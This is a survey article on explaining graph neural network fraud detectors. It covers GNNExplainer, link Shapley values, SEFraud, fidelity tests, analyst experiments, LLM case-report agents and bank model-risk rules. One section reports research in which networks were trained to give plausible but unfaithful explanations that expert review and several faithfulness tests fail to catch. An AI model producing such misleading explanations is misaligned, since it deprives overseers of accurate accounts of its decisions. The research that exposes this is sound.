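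loss = −log P(y | graph with masked links) + penalties

where y is the label to explain, here "fraud". One penalty grows with the sum of the masks, so that unneeded links fade out. Another pushes each mask towards 0 or 1.

For T, every mask starts at 0.5, and the network still divides by three when it averages the weakened messages. The log-odds are the mask of A plus the mask of B minus 2, so they start at −1, which is a probability of 0.27. Raising either mask makes "fraud" more likely, so gradient descent moves both towards 1. The mask of C has no effect on the score, so the size penalty lowers it. The final explanation contains A and B, and T's probability returns to 0.50. If the network divided by the sum of the masks instead, A alone would produce the same score as A and B together, and the penalties could drop either one.

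GNNExplainer uses a second mask for the features. It replaces an unimportant feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the graph, rather than with zero, because zero can be informative. The mask is meant to show which features mattered, but it is the same for every node.

That sharing can hide the reason for T's score. Two of the four payments went to new addresses, so randomising the address flags marks each payment as going to a new address half the time. This weakens the evidence from A and B but adds evidence from T and C. The average log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66. GNNExplainer could therefore drop the address flag even though it is the only column that affects the score.

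Finally, GNNExplainer drops the links with low mask values and returns the connected group that contains the payment. Ying and colleagues set a target of ten links for real graphs and kept at most five features. The procedure runs separately for each prediction, with 100 to 300 training steps.

GNNExplainer was tested on artificial graphs in which planted patterns, such as five nodes arranged like a house, determined the labels, so the right explanation was known. It picked out the planted links 17.1% more accurately on average than two alternatives, gradients and attention weights, and 43.0% more accurately on the hardest graph.

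An attention network computes a weight for every link, so these weights seem to offer an explanation without extra computation. Earlier fraud models such as SemiGNN used them to identify important neighbours, according to *FRACTION* (2026). Ying and colleagues object that a link has the same attention weight whichever prediction it contributes to. If B shares a card with payment D, the link between them has the same weight whether the analyst is asking about the score of B or of T, two steps away.

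### Importance without direction

A GNNExplainer mask measures how much a link matters but not whether it raised or lowered the score. The entropy formula also doesn't specify which label to explain. The entropy of the prediction for T is 1 bit, the maximum, with all three links and 0.84 bits with A and B alone. With no links it is 0.53 bits, because the fraud probability falls to 0.12 and the network predicts with fair confidence that T is legitimate. Minimizing entropy, as the formula literally requires, would therefore remove all three links and with them the evidence for the fraud flag.

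The loss above avoids this by specifying the label. The mask then keeps links that support "fraud" and removes both irrelevant links and links that count against it. From a mask value near zero for C, an analyst could not tell whether that payment was evidence against fraud or the network had ignored it. In fact, C lowers T's log-odds from 1.0 to 0.

Hieu points out that mutual information can only be positive, so the feature mask also leaves it unclear whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that integrated gradients, by contrast, gives positive and negative scores to both links and features. Masks are also not in log-odds, so they don't add up to the score, and a mask of 0.9 does not mean twice the effect of 0.45.

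### xFraud and the ratings of eBay's experts

Rao and colleagues added GNNExplainer to their xFraud system at eBay and compared its output with human judgement. They gave each node its own feature mask and ran 100 training steps per payment. They also tried thirteen measures of centrality, which rank links by their position in the graph. One of these, edge betweenness, counts how many shortest paths between nodes run through a link. It uses neither the fraud model nor the payments' features.

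For the comparison, Rao and colleagues drew 41 payments at random from the test set, 18 of them fraudulent, and took each payment's connected neighbourhood, or community. Five experts rated each node's importance to the prediction as low, medium or high. Pairs of experts agreed moderately, averaging 0.532 on a scale where random ratings score about 0. The experts did not rate links, so Rao and colleagues gave each link the average rating of the two nodes it connects. The top-k hit rate is the share of the k highest-rated links that a method also places in its own top k.

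| Links ranked by | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Random weights | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

GNNExplainer clearly matches the experts' ratings better than random weights do, but so does a measure that doesn't use the model. Both may favour links that are central to the community or close to the flagged payment, which experts would also tend to rate highly. Rao and colleagues observe that GNNExplainer gives its highest weights to the links nearest the payment. Agreement with the experts therefore shows that an explanation looks sensible to them, but it is weak evidence of what the network computed.

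The highest achievable top-5 scores are also low. An average community has 82 links, and about 21 of them tie for the highest rating, so Rao and colleagues broke ties at random. Where 21 links tie, even a perfect method would on average match only about 24% of the five links drawn. In the top 25, random weights score 0.791, which suggests that many communities are small.

GNNExplainer did better on some communities and centrality on others, so Rao and colleagues combined them in a weighted sum. They chose the weights on 21 communities and tested on the other 20. In the top 5, the better of two hybrids scored 0.4555 on the test communities, the other scored 0.4489, and betweenness centrality scored 0.4554. These results don't support their conclusion that the hybrid consistently outperforms both methods.

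Random tie-breaking can produce gaps larger than 0.0001. For the top 20, the weight search put all the weight on betweenness, making the hybrid identical to it, yet their scores differ by 0.0007. On the training communities, betweenness beat the hybrid in the top 5, 0.482 to 0.460. The only sizeable gain over betweenness on the test communities was in the top 10, where one hybrid scored 0.811 and betweenness 0.782.

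The case studies are more useful because they show how a link explanation can expose a mistake. In one, the network gave a legitimate payment a fraud probability of 0.972. The heaviest links led to a delivery address with many fraudulent orders, but eBay's investigators found that the account was honest. In another, the network missed a fraud whose heavy links led to six legitimate payments and three fraudulent ones. All six false alarms among the 41 cases came from communities with a single buyer, while six of the eight missed frauds came from communities with several buyers. So an investigator who sees one buyer and one busy address behind a flag has some reason to check before blocking the account.

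### Removing links, one at a time or in combination

The simplest way to find whether a link raises or lowers the score is to delete it, run the network again and note the change. But deleting one link at a time misses evidence that several links share. If T's device had only payments A and B, removing A would leave B, so the share of new addresses would still be 100% and T's log-odds would stay at 1.0. Removing only B would also leave them unchanged, so neither payment would appear to matter, although together they raise the log-odds by 3.0.

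Shapley values solve this if the links replace the features as the players. They then sum to the output with all links minus the output with none. For T with all three earlier orders, the methods compare as follows:

| Link to | GNNExplainer mask | Change when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | near 1 | +0.5 | +1.42 |
| B | near 1 | +0.5 | +1.42 |
| C | near 0 | −1.0 | −0.83 |
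| Total | | 0 | +2.0 |

A positive number means the link raises the log-odds. C comes first in a third of the orders and changes nothing. In another third it comes second, after A or B, and lowers the log-odds by 1.5. In the rest it comes last and lowers them by 1.0. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.83. The three links' Shapley values add up to 2.0, the full rise from −2 to 0, whereas the effects of removing each link on its own add up to 0.

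Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because there are so many combinations of links. A payment with 275 links has more than 10⁸² subsets. *Federated GNNs for EEG-Based Stroke Assessment*, which applies a method called EdgeSHAPer to links between brain regions, notes that computing exact values is infeasible for graphs with many links. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) estimates the values from a sample of subsets and runs many of them together on graphics processors. It samples subsets of every size, because earlier methods concentrated on very small and very large ones. According to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), which applies GNNShap in particle physics, the method first discards links that carry no messages to the node being explained.

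In a large fraud ring, each link's Shapley value can be small because many similar links share the credit. If forty similar fraudulent payments share a device and together raise the log-odds by 3.0, each link gets only 0.075, so a bank should add up the values by device before showing them to anyone.

Making the device a node of its own helps here. T then has one link to the device, and the device has links to A and B (C is again left out). The link from T to the device gets a Shapley value of +2.0, and the links to A and B get +0.5 each, because neither can affect T unless the link to the device is present. The explanation therefore puts the device first, and the device is what an investigator would want to block.

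Payments can affect a score jointly as well as separately. A and B each raise T's log-odds by 3.0 alone, but together they also raise them by 3.0 instead of 6.0, so their interaction is −3.0. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, calculate such interactions between nodes exactly. The amount of computation depends on how many nodes can send messages to one another, so the method suits their examples, molecules and water networks, better than a warehouse address with thousands of orders.

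### Hieu's three-part explanation

Hieu combines the two approaches for simulated J.P. Morgan payments. The analyst sees a GNNExplainer subgraph of up to 96 nodes, a bar chart of Shapley values for the payment's own features, and a second chart of Shapley values for its links. The subgraph shows what is connected, and the charts are meant to show whether each feature or link raises or lowers the score, which the subgraph leaves out.

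In one fraudulent withdrawal, the link to the client had the largest value in the second chart. The subgraph showed that the client had made several quick payments shortly before, to accounts in places such as Gabon and the Northern Mariana Islands. Hieu reads this as an account takeover, in which a thief moves money out of the victim's account and then withdraws it. The explanation works because the link leads to other payments that an analyst can inspect.

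Hieu admits that the three parts can conflict and leaves the analyst to resolve any conflict. One avoidable source of confusion is that the feature and link charts use opposite signs. In the feature chart, a negative bar means that the feature lowered the score. In the link chart, each bar is the score without the link minus the score with it, so a negative bar means that the link raised the score. In the withdrawal case, for example, the client's link is the main evidence of fraud but has a large negative bar.

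Other conflicts come from the methods themselves. For T, the subgraph would keep A and B because their new addresses raise the score, while the feature chart, which compares T with its neighbours, would show T's known address lowering it. Both are correct, since the subgraph reflects the addresses of A and B and the chart covers only T's own, but the analyst could not learn this from the page.

### What "causal" means in these explanations

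Some fraud papers describe link removal as causal. The term comes from Granger causality. One time series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) applied this idea to graphs, where a link counts as a cause if the network predicts worse without it.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose GNN detected less fraud than XGBoost on Bitcoin data, adapt that algorithm to a graph of wallets and transactions. They remove each link within four steps of the flagged node in turn and compute

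effect of a link = loss without the link − loss with the full graph

The method keeps links with a positive effect and selects the ten strongest that form a connected group. For T, labelled as fraud, removing A raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.97, so A qualifies, and so does B. Removing C lowers the loss to 0.31, so the method leaves C out.

That selection rule explains why one wallet's fraud probability rises in their results as the explanation shrinks. The network originally gave the wallet a probability of 0.84, but gave it 0.891 with only the ten chosen links and 0.96 with only six. Nguyen and colleagues take the ten-link figure as proof that those links drove the decision, since it is close to the original. But the probability rises because the rule keeps evidence for the label and discards evidence against it. T's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 for the same reason when C is removed.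 An investigator who saw only the chosen links would think the case was stronger than the network's original score indicates.

Removing a link and rerunning the network is an experiment on the network, so it can support a claim about what changed the score, but not a claim that sharing a device or dealing with a certain wallet caused the fraud. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Granger causality still relies on correlation and that hidden factors can make its results misleading. Their version also drops the time order that Granger's definition requires. Because the network ignores when transactions took place, a later transaction can appear as a "cause" of an earlier one's score.

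The method is also slow because it requires a separate run for each link. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) describes this problem and uses link removal only to produce training examples for a second network, which then generates explanations directly.

*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbour removal to help explain risk scores at the Royal Bank of Canada for businesses that deposit cheques after hours. The score is a weighted average of the outputs of XGBoost, an anomaly detector and GraphSAGE. For GraphSAGE, the method computes the size of the gradient of the fraud probability with respect to each neighbour's embedding, and the fraud probability with that neighbour minus the probability without it. A language model then turns these numbers, along with SHAP values for the tree models, into a few bullet points for fraud officers.

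The gradient and removal numbers can differ widely. T's network averages its neighbours, so the gradient is the same for A, B and C, whereas removal gives +0.12 for A and B and −0.23 for C. Removal is therefore the better guide for the bullet points, although it still misses evidence that neighbours share. Xu and colleagues say removal provides causal explanations, but this is true only of the network's output.

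The larger problem is that the graph model contributes little. On simulated data, it had an F1 score of 0.158 and caught 17% of the fraudulent clients, while XGBoost had an F1 score of 0.869 and caught 94%. A bullet point about a risky counterparty would be based on the graph model, which misses most fraud, and a fraud officer could easily give it the same weight as one based on XGBoost. Explanations don't delay decisions, because a separate program produces them after the score.

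### SEFraud, a detector that learns its own masks

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every payment. *SEFraud* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains the networks that produce its masks once, together with the detector. One network first computes an embedding for each node. A small network called FNet then takes the node's raw features, embedding and type, and returns a weight for each feature. Another, ENet, takes the embeddings at both ends of a link and the link's type, and returns a weight for the link. The detector receives the graph with these weights applied, so the masks affect its prediction.

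To make the masks meaningful, training also runs the detector with the masks reversed in sign. The loss is

loss = (1 − λ) × classification error + λ × max(0, d(y, p⁺) − d(y, p⁻) + α)

Here p⁺ is the prediction with the masks, p⁻ is the prediction with the masks reversed, and d is the distance from the true label y. The second part, a penalty, is zero only if p⁻ is farther from y than p⁺ is by at least the margin α, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1. If p⁺ is 0.20 from y, the penalty is zero when p⁻ is 0.90 from y and 0.05 when p⁻ is 0.25 from y.

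SEFraud's AUC on fake Yelp reviews was 0.868, compared with 0.799 for xFraud. On Amazon reviewers, it was 0.932, compared with xFraud's 0.925. On data simulated from the records of ICBC, China's largest bank, SEFraud reached 0.997, compared with 0.993 for the best alternative. It also found planted patterns better than GNNExplainer in all four artificial tests, though PGExplainer, which trains one explainer for many predictions, beat it in one.

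SEFraud's clearest advantage is speed. In a financial fraud system, it took 0.4 milliseconds per explanation, while GNNExplainer took about 7 seconds. The difference matters if a bank wants to explain every payment. If the bank explains only 1,000 flagged payments out of a million, GNNExplainer would finish in about two hours on one machine, and the bank could keep its current detector.

ICBC has deployed SEFraud. Li and colleagues trained it on one month of the bank's data and tested it on the next, where it reached an average AUC of 0.97 and a recall of 0.98. The nodes in this data are customers and their debts, and the features include overdue balances and subprime loans, so the task is closer to loan fraud than to card-not-present fraud. Each month's data has about 86,000 nodes and 18,000 links. Those links can connect at most 36,000 nodes, so at least 58% of the nodes have no links,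 and their scores can only be explained by their own features.

The bank's experts checked 100 randomly chosen nodes that SEFraud had flagged and found its explanations logical and consistent with their experience. In one explanation, the main link was a shareholding tie to a known fraudster, and the main features were a low behavioural score, a large sum already paid out and a large overdue balance. Li and colleagues do not report how many explanations the experts questioned or how the experts would have rated another method's explanations.

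SEFraud's masks also have two weaknesses as explanations. First, a link's weight depends only on its two ends and its type, so it is the same whichever node the analyst asks about. Ying and colleagues raise the same objection to attention. Second, a high weight lets a feature into the detector but doesn't show that the detector used it. T's network could give every amount a weight of 1 and still cancel the amounts out. Unlike GNNExplainer, SEFraud has no penalty that would push the weights of such features towards zero.

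### Which accounts, but not which of their details

For T, a link explanation identifies the device and the two earlier orders that matter. An investigator can look up who placed them, check for chargebacks and decide whether to block the device. A list of embedding dimensions would not identify the device or the orders.

But the explanation doesn't show what about A and B raised the score. If she opens their records, she finds two unusual things, large amounts and new addresses. The amounts may stand out more, since A's is two standard deviations above the average, but they had no effect on the score. She could easily write the wrong reason in the case file.

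GNNExplainer's shared feature mask can at best identify which column mattered, without showing whose value did. xFraud's version comes closer by giving each node its own mask, but the weights don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The experts rated only nodes, so nobody compared the feature weights with human judgement. A more complete approach is to use link Shapley values to pick out the ten most influential payments, then use feature attribution to explain those. With the 431 features of the IEEE-CIS data, the analyst's software would sort through 4,310 contributions instead of nearly 119,000.

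*FRACTION* describes another way to fill the gap. A model moves through the graph step by step, gathers detailed records from a few relevant neighbours, and writes an explanation in which each claim rests on a record the analyst can check. She could read that orders A and B went to new addresses and confirm it. However, a record can be accurate without being the reason for the score. She could also confirm that order A was unusually large, even if its size had no effect on the score.

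## Whether the explanations are accurate and help fraud analysts

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, plausible if it matches what an expert would expect, and useful if it makes the expert's decisions faster or better. For example, an explanation that attributed payment T's score to large earlier orders would match the records and might convince an expert, but it would misdescribe the model. Each property needs its own test, and many fraud researchers run none of these tests. Uddin and Aziz cite a review in which more than 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection used the model's detection performance to judge the quality of its explanations.

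### Deleting links to test faithfulness

The usual test deletes part of the graph and reruns the network. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define its two standard measures, which for a single payment amount to

Fid+ = p(whole graph) − p(graph without the explanation)

Fid− = p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone)

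Here p is the probability that the network gives to its prediction. Fid+ and Fid− are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a Fid− near zero.

In the version of T whose device has only two earlier orders, A and B, both to new addresses, T's fraud probability is 0.73. Removing the links to A and B lowers it to 0.12, so an explanation consisting of these two links has a Fid+ of 0.61.

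Now suppose every payment in the training data had at least one link, and the network contains one more unit, which computes max(0, 1 − number of links) and adds three times the result to the log-odds. The unit outputs zero for every training payment, so training never changes the factor of three, which keeps its random starting value.

| | Network without the unit | Network with the unit |
|---|---|---|
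| T with links to A and B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T without links | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Fid+ of the explanation | 0.61 | 0 |

The two networks give the same score to every payment that has a link, and A and B matter equally in both. Yet the test rates the same explanation as excellent for one network and worthless for the other. This happens because deleting the links creates a payment unlike any in the training data, and the network's output for such a payment is arbitrary.

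This could easily happen with real payment graphs. Rao and colleagues left out neighbourhoods with fewer than five payments when they built the eBay datasets, so a test that keeps only a few links may produce graphs smaller than any their network learned from. Zheng and colleagues give an example from chemistry, a dataset in which a group of three atoms makes a molecule likely to cause mutations, so the correct explanation has only two links, far fewer than a whole molecule. *GInX-Eval* (2023) adds that the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete.

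Deleting features causes the same problem. If the amount is in pounds, setting it to zero creates a zero-pound order, which no shop would accept. Substituting the amount from another real payment avoids this, but it can still produce impossible combinations, such as a British postcode with a Canadian billing region.

### Corrected measures and what they miss

Zheng and colleagues address this by deleting a random part of the links, repeating this many times and averaging the results, so that most of the altered graphs stay close to the original. If each of T's links has an even chance of deletion, at least one survives in three draws out of four. The difference in Fid+ between the two networks then shrinks from 0.61 to 0.15. On synthetic and real datasets, the robust measures agreed better than the standard ones with comparisons against known correct explanations.

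The correction also lowers the scores of good explanations. T's score stays the same as long as either A or B remains, so the correct explanation scores only 0.15 even on the network without the extra unit. An auditor can use these scores to compare explanations of the same payment, but a low score alone doesn't show that an explanation is bad.

Zheng and colleagues ruled out retraining the network because an evaluator often has access only to its outputs. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model before the test, which makes the altered inputs less unfamiliar to it. In the example, this could lead the model to correct the stray factor of three. The drawback is that the tested model is then not exactly the one that scored the payment.

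Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) scored the explanations of three networks from 0 to 100. When they replaced the unimportant part of each graph with that of another and removed some links, LECI came first with 81 and GSAT second with 78. When they only removed links from the unimportant part, GSAT led by 84 to 82. They conclude that a bank that certifies its own explanations must disclose the test settings, since it could otherwise choose settings that raise its scores.

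Azzolin and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant links to an explanation does not lower its Fid+. T's one-layer network uses only A and B. If an explanation lists A, B and fifty payments that send T no messages, deleting all 52 has the same effect as deleting A and B, so Fid+ is again 0.61. An investigator who followed that list would look into fifty unrelated payments. Azzolin and colleagues therefore delete a fixed number of links at a time, based on the average graph size in the dataset. The more irrelevant links an explanation contains, the smaller the chance that a deletion includes one that matters. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while their own measure fell from 54 to 34.

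A perfect faithfulness score is not a sensible goal. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a network distinguishes every possible neighbourhood from every other, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative because it has to include everything the network used. A short explanation of such a network always leaves something out, so the tests can only measure how much.

### Networks that supply their own explanations

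Self-explaining networks may have the same problem, although their design seems to avoid it. An extractor selects a piece of the graph, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that piece alone. An early study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the dataset and was hard to take for granted in any of the designs it tested.

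*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a network's explanations can fail completely while its predictions are accurate. To apply its argument to payments, suppose every neighbourhood contains one node for the currency and one for the card network. The extractor uses all the accounts and devices to determine whether the payment is fraudulent. If it is, the extractor selects the currency node, and if not, the card network node. The classifier only has to learn that the currency node means fraud. Every prediction can be correct, yet the analyst is told that the model flagged the payment because it was in pounds, even though every legitimate payment that day was also in pounds.

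Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They then deliberately trained three designs on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations. In eleven of the twelve combinations of design and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They ran several faithfulness tests on these explanations, and a sound test should reject all of them. The table shows the percentage rejected, as a range over the three designs.

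| Dataset | Fid− | Robust Fid− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes (artificial) | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

The researchers proposed the extension sufficiency test (EST) themselves. It starts from the explanation, adds back different combinations of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. In the currency example, adding back only the honest accounts would make the extractor select the card network node, and the prediction would flip. The researchers tried 50 combinations per explanation. On the artificial data, more attempts raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

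EST has weaknesses too. It can reject a faithful explanation because one of the combinations it tests is unlike the training data, and it cannot detect unnecessary parts of an explanation. One network passed the test on every sentence because it returned the whole graph as its explanation.

These failures also occur without any manipulation. After ordinary training on the handwritten digits, one design classified 87% of the images correctly but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design highlighted the digit, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. A bank therefore cannot infer from a network's design or accuracy that its explanations are sound. The networks in these experiments classified whole graphs, not single nodes such as payments, although Azzolin and colleagues describe a similar failure for nodes.

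Expert approval doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to produce explanations very close to what people expect, while the predictions also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. Likewise, the explanation for a fraud prediction could show a new delivery address but omit the customer's nationality, even though the model used both. The expert reviews of xFraud at eBay and SEFraud at ICBC tested whether the explanations looked right, so they could not have detected such a model.

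### Two experiments with working fraud analysts

Two experiments have tested whether explanations improve decisions in real payment reviews. The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), came mostly from researchers at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. Three professional analysts reviewed payments from an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's deployed model, a variant of a random forest, to classify. For the first 200 payments they saw only the payment data, and for the next 200 they also saw the model's score. For the last 900 they also saw an explanation from one of three methods, each used for 300 payments. The methods were SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around the payment; and TreeInterpreter, which follows the payment's path through the trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if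 they raised it and green if they lowered it.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer but closer to normal working conditions. Half of the payments in the study by Jesus and colleagues were fraudulent, whereas the true rate among payments sent for review was 15%. The second study used the true rate and let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. It used 500 payments for each condition and added two controls, explanations with randomly chosen features and explanations with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the timestamp.

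The second study also measured the cost of wrong decisions in money, because accuracy gives a $10 order the same weight as a $1,000 one. Under the study's chosen weights, approving a $100 fraud costs the retailer $300, including card network penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a genuine $100 order costs $80, since some customers pay another way and most come back. Revenue lost is the total cost of wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

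| Analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus | Seconds, Jesus | Accuracy, Amarasinghe | Seconds, Amarasinghe | Revenue lost, Amarasinghe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| + SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| + TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| + LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
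| + random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| + irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts about 25% faster but reduced their accuracy to roughly that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but no difference from the score alone was statistically significant. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. The explanations with random features did about as well as the real ones.

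The unrealistic fraud rate may account for much of the disagreement. The analysts were used to a queue in which most payments are genuine, and in the first experiment they caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts' expectations could have lowered their accuracy on a balanced sample.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance in the second experiment. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If frauds and genuine orders had the same average value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, while the real analysts lost 9% to 12%. The analysts' reviews therefore saved revenue, but the explanations did not increase the savings.

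Analysts were nevertheless sure of their decision more often with a real explanation (27% to 36% of cases) than with the score alone (24%). They also rated the information as better, but they passed about as many payments to senior colleagues as before. A bank that surveyed its staff about an explanation tool could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the tool only slowed them down.

Both experiments were small. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and 500 payments at a 15% fraud rate contain only about 75 frauds, so a moderate increase in the number caught would be hard to detect. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, so practice could explain part of why analysts worked faster with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time the random ones appeared. The results rule out a large benefit from these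 explanations in this job, but not a modest one.

### No comparable test of graph explanations

All the explanations in the two experiments were lists of table features. No published experiment appears to have measured whether working analysts make better decisions when they see the accounts and links behind a score. Hieu argues that a static graph alone is vague and open to conflicting interpretations, so he added charts, but he did not test either version on analysts.

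Graph explanations might work better than feature lists. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score and the explanations added little because the model used the same signals as the analysts, who could already see the addresses, device data and card history on their screens. A graph could show a link to a fraudulent order on someone else's account, which analysts may not already see. But a graph takes time to read, and the one clear drawback of the feature lists was the extra seconds they took.

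A fair test would need the controls that Amarasinghe and colleagues introduced, especially a condition in which the analyst sees randomly chosen links. It should also measure what happens after the first decision. If a graph explanation leads an analyst to block a phone before the fraud ring has used its remaining cards, her accuracy on the current payment would not reflect that benefit.

After the experiment, the analysts asked for two improvements that also apply to graphs. They wanted to know how the highlighted features fitted the organisation's past decisions, and they wanted the interface to direct them to the relevant parts of the record so they didn't have to scan all of it. For payment T, the interface could open the device's earlier orders with the addresses highlighted, instead of drawing a network diagram.

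### A language model that overruled the classifier

Language models can turn scores, attributions and records into a written case report. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma tested whether a language model could also improve the decision. The test used an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model far behind current ones. For each case, the agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP values, data on the accounts involved, and the distance to the most similar known frauds and legitimate transfers. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

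Sharma gave the agent 60 of PaySim's simulated transfers, half of them fraudulent, with classifier scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent classified 39 correctly, while a rule that flagged every transfer scoring at least 0.5 classified 43 correctly. The two disagreed on eight transfers, and in six of them the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, each time with a coherent rationale. If each reversal were equally likely to be right or wrong, six or more errors in eight would occur about 14% of the time. The test therefore doesn't prove that the agent does harm, but it gives no sign that the agent helps.

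In all eight reversals, the classifier's score was above 0.5, but the agent chose "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate transfer was more similar to the transaction than the nearest fraud was. For example, one fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 was at a distance of 0.014 from the nearest legitimate transfer and 0.072 from the nearest fraud. The agent described the classifier's score of 0.677 as the strongest evidence in its rationale, but still chose "not fraud".

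The comparison of distances may have been biased. PaySim has more than 700 legitimate transfers for every fraud. If Sharma's reference pools have a similar ratio, almost any transfer will have a close match among the legitimate ones because there are so many of them. A better model might have detected this, but it would be better to compare pools of equal size.

The agent never chose to escalate, so Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule caught two cases, both errors by the agent, but Sharma devised it after looking at the same 60 cases. The transcripts also made it possible to find out why the agent went wrong.

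### Tying every claim to a record

*FRACTION* gives the language model a narrower job, which is to explain a risk label supplied with the case. The model starts with a short extract from each neighbour's record and can request longer text where needed. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the best example investigations produced by a larger one, DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, scored the reports from 1 to 5. Support for the claims in the records made up 35% of the score, correct use of the links and usefulness to a reviewer 25% each, agreement with the label 10%, and brevity 5%. A report needed a score of 3 to pass. Each dataset had 400 test cases.

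| Dataset | FRACTION, mark | FRACTION, passed | Best alternative, mark | Best alternative, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3.71 | 92% | 2.69 | 37% |
| Amazon reviews | 4.17 | 99% | 2.56 | 24% |
| Advertisers | 4.10 | 94% | 3.03 | 46% |

FRACTION's lead is large, but the comparison favours it because its training examples were chosen with the same marking scheme, so the model learned what scores well. People marked only 20 reports from each of the two review datasets. Their marks correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.72 for Yelp and 0.46 for Amazon, and they agreed with it on whether a report passed in 95% of Yelp cases and 100% of Amazon cases. That agreement is weaker evidence if most of the marked reports were FRACTION's, because nearly all of those pass. Generating a report takes five or six seconds, fast enough for a review queue. None of the data consists of card payments.

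FRACTION's "faithfulness" also differs from what Fid+ measures, because the judge compares claims with the records and not with the fraud model. The label is an input, so the system would write an equally fluent report for a false alarm, and the marking scheme would reward it for agreeing with the label. Sharma's agent could at least disagree with the classifier, so Sharma could count its mistakes. FRACTION's results show that a language model can document a case well, but they are not evidence that the case is sound.

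A bank could check a written claim against its fraud model by editing the record that the claim cites and rerunning the network. For payment T, changing the addresses on A and B to known ones lowers the log-odds from 1.0 to −2, so a report that mentions the new addresses passes. Changing the two amounts to average ones doesn't change the score, so a report that attributes the score to large orders fails. Changing A's address alone lowers the log-odds to −0.5, whereas deleting A while keeping B would change nothing. The edited graph keeps all its links and has ordinary values in every field, so the network is much less likely to receive a payment unlike any in its training data.

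## What financial rules require to be explained

The American guidance that Uddin and Aziz cite never required fraud models to explain each decision, and the banking agencies withdrew it in April 2026. Researchers often claim that regulators forbid models that cannot do this. Uddin and Aziz, for example, call a model that cannot show why it flagged a specific payment "from a compliance standpoint, not deployable". European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it is unclear whether this covers declined card payments. The rules are stricter when a bank closes an account or uses the same model to judge credit.

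### American guidance on model risk

Uddin and Aziz rely on three documents. Two of them, OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and SR 11-7, are the same 2011 guidance on model risk, issued by two bank regulators. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or its staff misuse it. The third document is a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced all three with a single text, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

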